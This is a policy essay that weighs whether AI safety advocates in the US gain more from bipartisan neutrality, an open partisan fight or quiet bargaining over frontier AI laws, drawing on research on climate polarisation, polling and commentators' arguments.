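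Even a good dataset would leave some doubt about whether officials would have been milder without opposition. Private messages and drafts could help, and the new committees can ask for them, though presidents often refuse to hand over communications with their advisers. A draft from before 8 September that already called fears of an AI takeover a hoax would be strong evidence that Trump did not get the idea from either the companies' warnings that month or the Democrats' response.

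## Whether partisanship helps or harms AI safety

People who want stricter rules for frontier models disagree about whether a fight between the parties would help them. Some try to keep the subject out of elections. Others think a popular cause gains from a fight, because politicians who resist it lose votes. Still others would rather bargain in private and let anyone take the credit.

### The case for neutrality

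One argument for neutrality borrows the "punctuated equilibrium" model of policymaking from *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In this model, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles a subject for years, treats it as technical, and changes policy in small steps. Then a disaster, a social movement or a new way of describing the problem pushes the subject into open party conflict, and policy can change suddenly and drastically.

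Gun control fits the model well. Until the late 1970s, people mostly discussed it as a way to prevent crime. In 1977, members of the National Rifle Association shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and gun laws became a matter of identity. Some states now let people carry a gun without a permit, while others let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous.

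Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. AI safety needs rules that last for many years.
2. The parties take turns in power.
3. If one party defines itself against AI safety, only the other will pass rules.
4. The first party will repeal those rules when it returns to power.
5. So advocates should stop either party from defining itself that way.

In practice, neutrality means finding sponsors from both parties for every bill and giving conservative and liberal journalists the same early access to research. Some advocates would also avoid close ties to campaigns against biased algorithms, which many Republicans regard as a left-wing cause. Another idea is a confidential database of accidents at AI labs, like the one American aviation uses, so that both parties argue from the same facts.

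The best evidence for the fourth premise is Biden's executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months. But a statute is much harder to remove than an order. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, in 2010 without a single Republican vote. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, yet their attempt to repeal it fell one vote short in the Senate. They later cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. A partisan AI law might also survive in weakened form, especially if it relied on an official who could decline to use it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the commerce secretary decide whether to suspend a dangerous model.

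The third premise is probably too optimistic about Washington. Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, so a party-line fight would usually end without a federal law, leaving nothing to repeal. A single party can do more in the states, as California and New York have shown, as long as Congress doesn't override their laws.

Staying neutral may also be impossible. As AI affects more people, more politicians will want to talk about it, and they will look for ways to differ from their opponents. An idea that offends nobody is also easy to ignore. Even when an issue is partisan, people in both parties can still agree on some policies. Most people in both parties support keeping guns from someone under a restraining order for domestic violence, even after decades of fighting over gun laws.

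### The case for a fight

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that advocates worry too much about partisan allies. His argument depends on AI regulation being popular:

1. Most voters want the government to regulate AI companies firmly, and many now care about it.
2. A politician who takes up a popular cause looks better, and the cause looks no worse.
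3. Criticism therefore costs the politicians who resist the cause and helps their opponents.
4. Politicians give way when resistance costs them enough.
5. So advocates should welcome allies with large audiences, including partisan ones.

To support the second premise, Lovely cites a post by Bernie Sanders opposing Flock cameras, which record the license plates of passing cars. Many people on the right shared it with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based", meaning roughly that he was right for once. This shows that some conservatives can separate a cause from its messenger, but not how common they are, since anyone put off by Sanders may have scrolled past.

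Lovely does not want the right to become hostile to AI safety, and he favours funding conservative groups that worry about AI. He doubts that many would refuse money from someone who also funds the left, because corporations regularly give to both parties. The exception would be a donor as famous for partisanship as George Soros or Charles Koch.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, in the newsletter Transformer, makes a related case for a broad coalition that turns people's anxiety and anger about AI into political action. Carefully hedged demands, such as asking companies to pause if all the others do, attract few people to a protest, while a campaign against the power of billionaires could attract many more. Hindustan Times reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon both warned about technology "oligarchs" at a Washington gathering on 15 September 2026. But people who join because they dislike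 billionaires may be satisfied with a tax on them, which would do nothing to make a model safer.

Polls support the first half of Lovely's first premise better than the second. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that majorities of both parties think the government has done too little about AI, but that more voters in the midterms cited other issues, including the Iran war and immigration enforcement. The newsletter also notes how quickly politicians changed their positions on data centres to match public opinion, which is good evidence that pressure works when voters have a specific demand. But developers can improve models without more computing power, so advocates could win many fights over data centres without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

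The fourth premise has a further problem. Lovely wants to put pressure on Trump, who may be able to halt frontier development alone, but Trump cannot run for president again. If he resists, the electoral damage would fall mostly on his party. That could still influence Republicans who plan to run in 2028. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a likely candidate, has already distanced himself from Trump's position, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

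### Policy change or tactical retreat

Lovely's two examples of Trump giving way are tariffs and the deployment of immigration agents in Minneapolis. He thinks partisan criticism worked in both cases because the policies were unpopular. It matters whether Trump changed his policy or only retreated for a while, because a politician who retreats keeps the same goal and may return to it when the pressure eases.

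The tariffs look more like a retreat. In April 2025, Trump suspended most of his new country-by-country tariffs for 90 days, a week after announcing them, but he kept a 10% tariff on most imports and raised the rate on China. Government bond prices had been falling sharply, so it is hard to credit the suspension to his critics alone. If the markets changed his mind, the example is discouraging for AI safety, because investors would probably object to a halt in AI development. Lovely himself expects it to be extremely hard to get Trump to do anything he thinks will hurt the stock market.

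In Minneapolis, federal agents had shot and killed two people before the administration reduced its forces there. The deaths may have influenced that decision more than partisan criticism did, although the criticism helped keep them in the news. The administration could also withdraw agents from one city without changing national immigration policy.

Lovely's third example is Biden, whose handling of the Mexican border was unpopular. Republican attacks didn't make him want a looser policy, and in June 2024 he restricted asylum claims at the border. This is the best of the three examples because policy actually changed in the direction his critics wanted.

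Pressure over the border made Biden act, but it also gave Republicans, who were winning the argument, a reason to avoid settling the issue. In early 2024, senators from both parties negotiated a bill to tighten border controls. Trump urged Republicans to reject it, and most did. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, accused Trump of wanting to leave the problem unsolved so he could blame Biden for it.

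Democrats could face the same temptation over AI. At a party conference in Denver after the midterms, Democrats described Trump's position as a gift to them, the Associated Press reports. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, said neither party had an advantage on AI at the start of the election cycle but Democrats now led, thanks to Trump. His group spent $6.5 million on the midterms and is putting another $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI. Democrats may still want a law, but a compromise signed by Trump would remove some of the contrast between them and him on the issue.

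A temporary retreat by Trump would help some advocates more than others. Someone who wants frontier developers to stop for six months while the government writes rules might need him to give way only once. A system of audits has to work every year, including years when the issue gets little attention. The September accord is somewhere between the two, since Trump accepted outside audits under pressure, but neither he nor the companies have to continue the arrangement.

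### What happened with climate change

People who fear a partisan fight over AI often point to climate change. Republicans and Democrats differed little in their beliefs about climate change before the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. In Gallup's polls, the gap between the parties in the share of people who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*.

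The usual explanation for Republican scepticism about climate change is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks misled the public. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested a different explanation, that Democratic politicians made Republicans more sceptical by campaigning on the issue. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to estimate public scepticism in each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and in each year from 1986. They also used software to track messages from each party's politicians in the news. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic messages became more common.

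Something else could have caused both changes, so the researchers also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Republicans who saw a message from Democratic politicians endorsing climate science reported more sceptical views. The experiment is better evidence of causation, though people who do online tasks aren't typical voters, and the effect of a single message may not last.

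In their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula report that Democratic politicians appeared in over half of climate stories at times, and that at least 90% of Democrats' messages supported the science or called for action. Republican politicians appeared in fewer than 10% of stories in the later years. Under George W. Bush, less than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science. Voters therefore heard a clear message from Democrats but little from Republicans, whose messages were mixed.

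Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, was the most prominent messenger on climate change. He released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, when 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him. The next year he featured in more than half of Fox News's stories about climate change. Gore did more than anyone to bring it to public attention. Merkley and Stecula think there is often a trade-off between getting attention for an issue and keeping it out of party politics.

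Merkley and Stecula's findings explain voters better than they explain politicians. The researchers accept that the industry's campaign may have had an important influence on Republicans in office, even if it hardly reached the public. A senator who opposed climate laws because of donors would have opposed them no matter how tactfully Gore spoke.

An online comment titled *climate change issue worked out with polarization involved* questions whether the comparison with climate change is useful. It argues that climate policy has support from both sides in most countries, and that polarisation has done less harm than other obstacles. This is less reassuring for AI, because most of the leading developers are American. Other countries could cut their own emissions while American politicians argued, but they can't make rules for training models in California.

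### How AI differs from climate change

Oil companies mostly fought climate policy, at least at first, while the heads of several AI companies have asked for rules. This should make it harder for Republicans to treat regulation as an attack on business. But companies can ask for regulation in general and still oppose each particular bill. As of mid-September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's support of California's law was the only case of a lab fully backing one of the main state or federal proposals.

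AI safety also has more conservative messengers than climate change had. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. The group Humans First organised the letter. Merkley and Stecula recommend conservative messengers because they know which arguments persuade other conservatives. But the signers didn't persuade Trump to require testing. Within weeks, he signed an order that made it voluntary.

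Republican voters are already worried about AI, but that may not keep the issue from becoming partisan, as climate change did. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 53% of Republicans in an Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 58% in the June and July survey. The rise is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a backlash. However, voters in the two parties also agreed about climate change before Kyoto. Their present agreement about AI shows that Republicans are open to the subject now, but they might not stay open after several years of hearing about it mainly from Democrats.

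Voters are easier to influence on new issues. Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that politicians' rhetoric was a large part of why conservatives doubted global warming, but had nothing to do with their doubts about evolution. People had religious reasons to reject evolution long before any current politician mentioned it. Most voters have thought about AI for only a few years, so their views on it are probably more like those on climate change. But politicians may find it harder to talk voters out of worrying about losing a job or about a child's attachment to a chatbot.

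Trump's role is perhaps the most worrying difference between the politics of AI and climate change. During the Bush years, Republican politicians mostly sent unclear messages about climate science, while Trump has plainly called AI catastrophe a hoax. Republicans might therefore hear Democrats promoting AI safety and their own president rejecting it. In the coronavirus pandemic, many Republican leaders at first called the virus a hoax or compared it to flu, then took it more seriously as it spread, and their voters followed. The parties later moved apart again. A serious AI accident might also briefly bring the parties closer, leaving advocates only a short time to pass a law.

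One experiment suggests that party conflict over AI may not follow the climate pattern. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested how people in several countries responded to competing political arguments about AI and automation. The arguments changed which policies people preferred, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. This complicates the case for neutrality, since there was less polarisation to fear, and for Lovely's strategy, since there was less public motivation to use. But the arguments were about AI's economic effects, and people may react differently to a warning that an AI model could kill them.

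### The case for quiet bargaining

Congress passes many laws that hardly anyone hears about. When a bill gets little attention, members can make deals with the other party without explaining themselves to angry supporters, and a president has less reason to take a side. The Senate AI caucus worked this way, and 15 of its bills became law.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is sceptical of seeking more publicity. In *Seductive Salience*, he questions whether getting Sanders to talk about AI safety counts as a win. He thinks AI politics will be more about politics than about AI, so advocates could attract a lot of attention but have little control over what politicians do with it. In "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement", an essay in his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, he warns the field about "summoning spirits it cannot control".

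The caucus's record also shows the limit of this approach, because none of its 15 laws restricted private developers. Quiet negotiation favours people who already have access to decision-makers, which advocates of AI safety rarely do. In 2026, for example, Sacks and other industry figures talked Trump out of stricter oversight. Silence about AI also benefits the industry if the alternative is a new law. Representative Greg Casar says political consultants advise clients to avoid the subject altogether so that a super PAC won't spend millions against them, Straight Arrow News reports.

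The collapse of Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn's deal on state AI laws in 2025 is the best argument against relying on private talks. But the public pressure that broke the deal came from both parties, so the alternative to private talks doesn't have to be partisan campaigning. Blackburn points out in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that more than two dozen states had passed AI safeguards in the previous year, so the Republican governors who objected were partly defending their own states' laws.

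Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan worked out a draft of the Great American AI Act in private talks, then published it and asked for comments. Hendrix reports that the leaders of the House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Public criticism improved the proposal, and the later FRONTIER Act won over at least one of the draft's critics.

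Other private talks could leave AI safety out. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* describes closed-door meetings on a package of children's protections that might attract enough votes to override state AI laws. People at the meetings said the White House was eager for a package that could pass both chambers but would not say which bills it supported. Such a deal could give each party something it wants, but it could also end the states' frontier AI laws without replacing them with federal safety duties, and advocates might learn the terms too late to object.

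### Possible compromises

Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that neither party can get what it wants alone, and that pre-emption will require a compromise between them even with the White House's support. The obvious trade is pre-emption for binding safety rules, and the disagreement is over how much of each.

Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, thinks supporters of federal rules may have to compromise on shutdown powers and the range of harms a bill covers. A bill limited to catastrophic risks would be closer to what Cruz has said he wants. Anthropic is a major funder of Carson's group, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, so critics who suspect the large labs of writing their own rules may also suspect his compromise. But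 a narrow bill would bind the large labs most, which makes that suspicion less convincing.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET suggests that Democrats start by matching their proposals to the White House's March framework, which covers familiar concerns such as children and electricity costs. He warns that they may struggle to do this and still convince constituents that a bill addresses all their concerns, AP reports. For AI safety, the larger problem is that Democrats could match the framework closely and pass a popular law that did almost nothing about loss of control.

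Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thinks the veto could lead to a milder law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he expects Congress to want heavy regulation and Trump to resist it, and hopes they will compromise on light rules for the main concerns. This is plausible if both sides prefer some law to none, but Democrats may prefer to keep the state laws.

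Carson's proposal would keep the rules on the most dangerous models and drop many of the more familiar concerns, while Daniels's would start from the familiar concerns and might lose those rules. An advocate who cares mainly about AI safety should prefer Carson's, but a Democrat who has to win over voters worried about chatbots and electricity bills might well prefer Daniels's.

### When each approach would work

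Whether a strict partisan law is better than a mild bipartisan one depends partly on when the danger comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year. A strict law would remove 60% of that risk but last four years before the other party repealed it. A mild law would remove 25% and last twelve years.

| When the risk occurs | Risk prevented by the strict law | Risk prevented by the mild law |
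|---|---|---|
| Every year for twelve years | 2.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Only in the first four years | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |

If the risk continues for twelve years, the mild law prevents more of it because it lasts. If the dangerous period is short, perhaps because researchers learn to control the models, the strict law prevents more even though it won't last. It is then the better choice only if its chance of passing is more than about 42% of the mild law's.

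Neutrality therefore appeals most to people who expect the danger to last for decades and think Republicans would turn against a cause that Democrats adopted. It also works only if the issue gets enough attention for Congress to pass a binding law without a campaign. If members will pass only research programmes and voluntary standards when voters aren't paying attention, the resulting policy is too weak to be worth protecting.

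Lovely's strategy would work best if voters cared enough about frontier safety to punish politicians over it, and if the politician under pressure could settle the matter quickly. It suits a presidential order to stop training the largest models better than a statute, because a statute needs votes from Republicans who may hold safe seats, where Democratic criticism does them no harm. The strategy would also have to keep some Republicans on the side of regulation. The new group Irreplaceable is about to test public pressure with a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that support for unrestrained development would eventually "break dramatically".

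Quiet bargaining needs two parties that each want something from the other, advocates who know what is being negotiated, and terms that members can defend once they are public. The first condition exists now but may not last. Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support some kind of pause, which would make a narrow deal with Trump look like a surrender. Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* in August 2026 that both parties would enter 2027 feeling that they could not face another election having done nothing about AI. If he and Carson are both right, the best time for a compromise is early 2027, before the presidential candidates begin competing over who would be toughest on AI.
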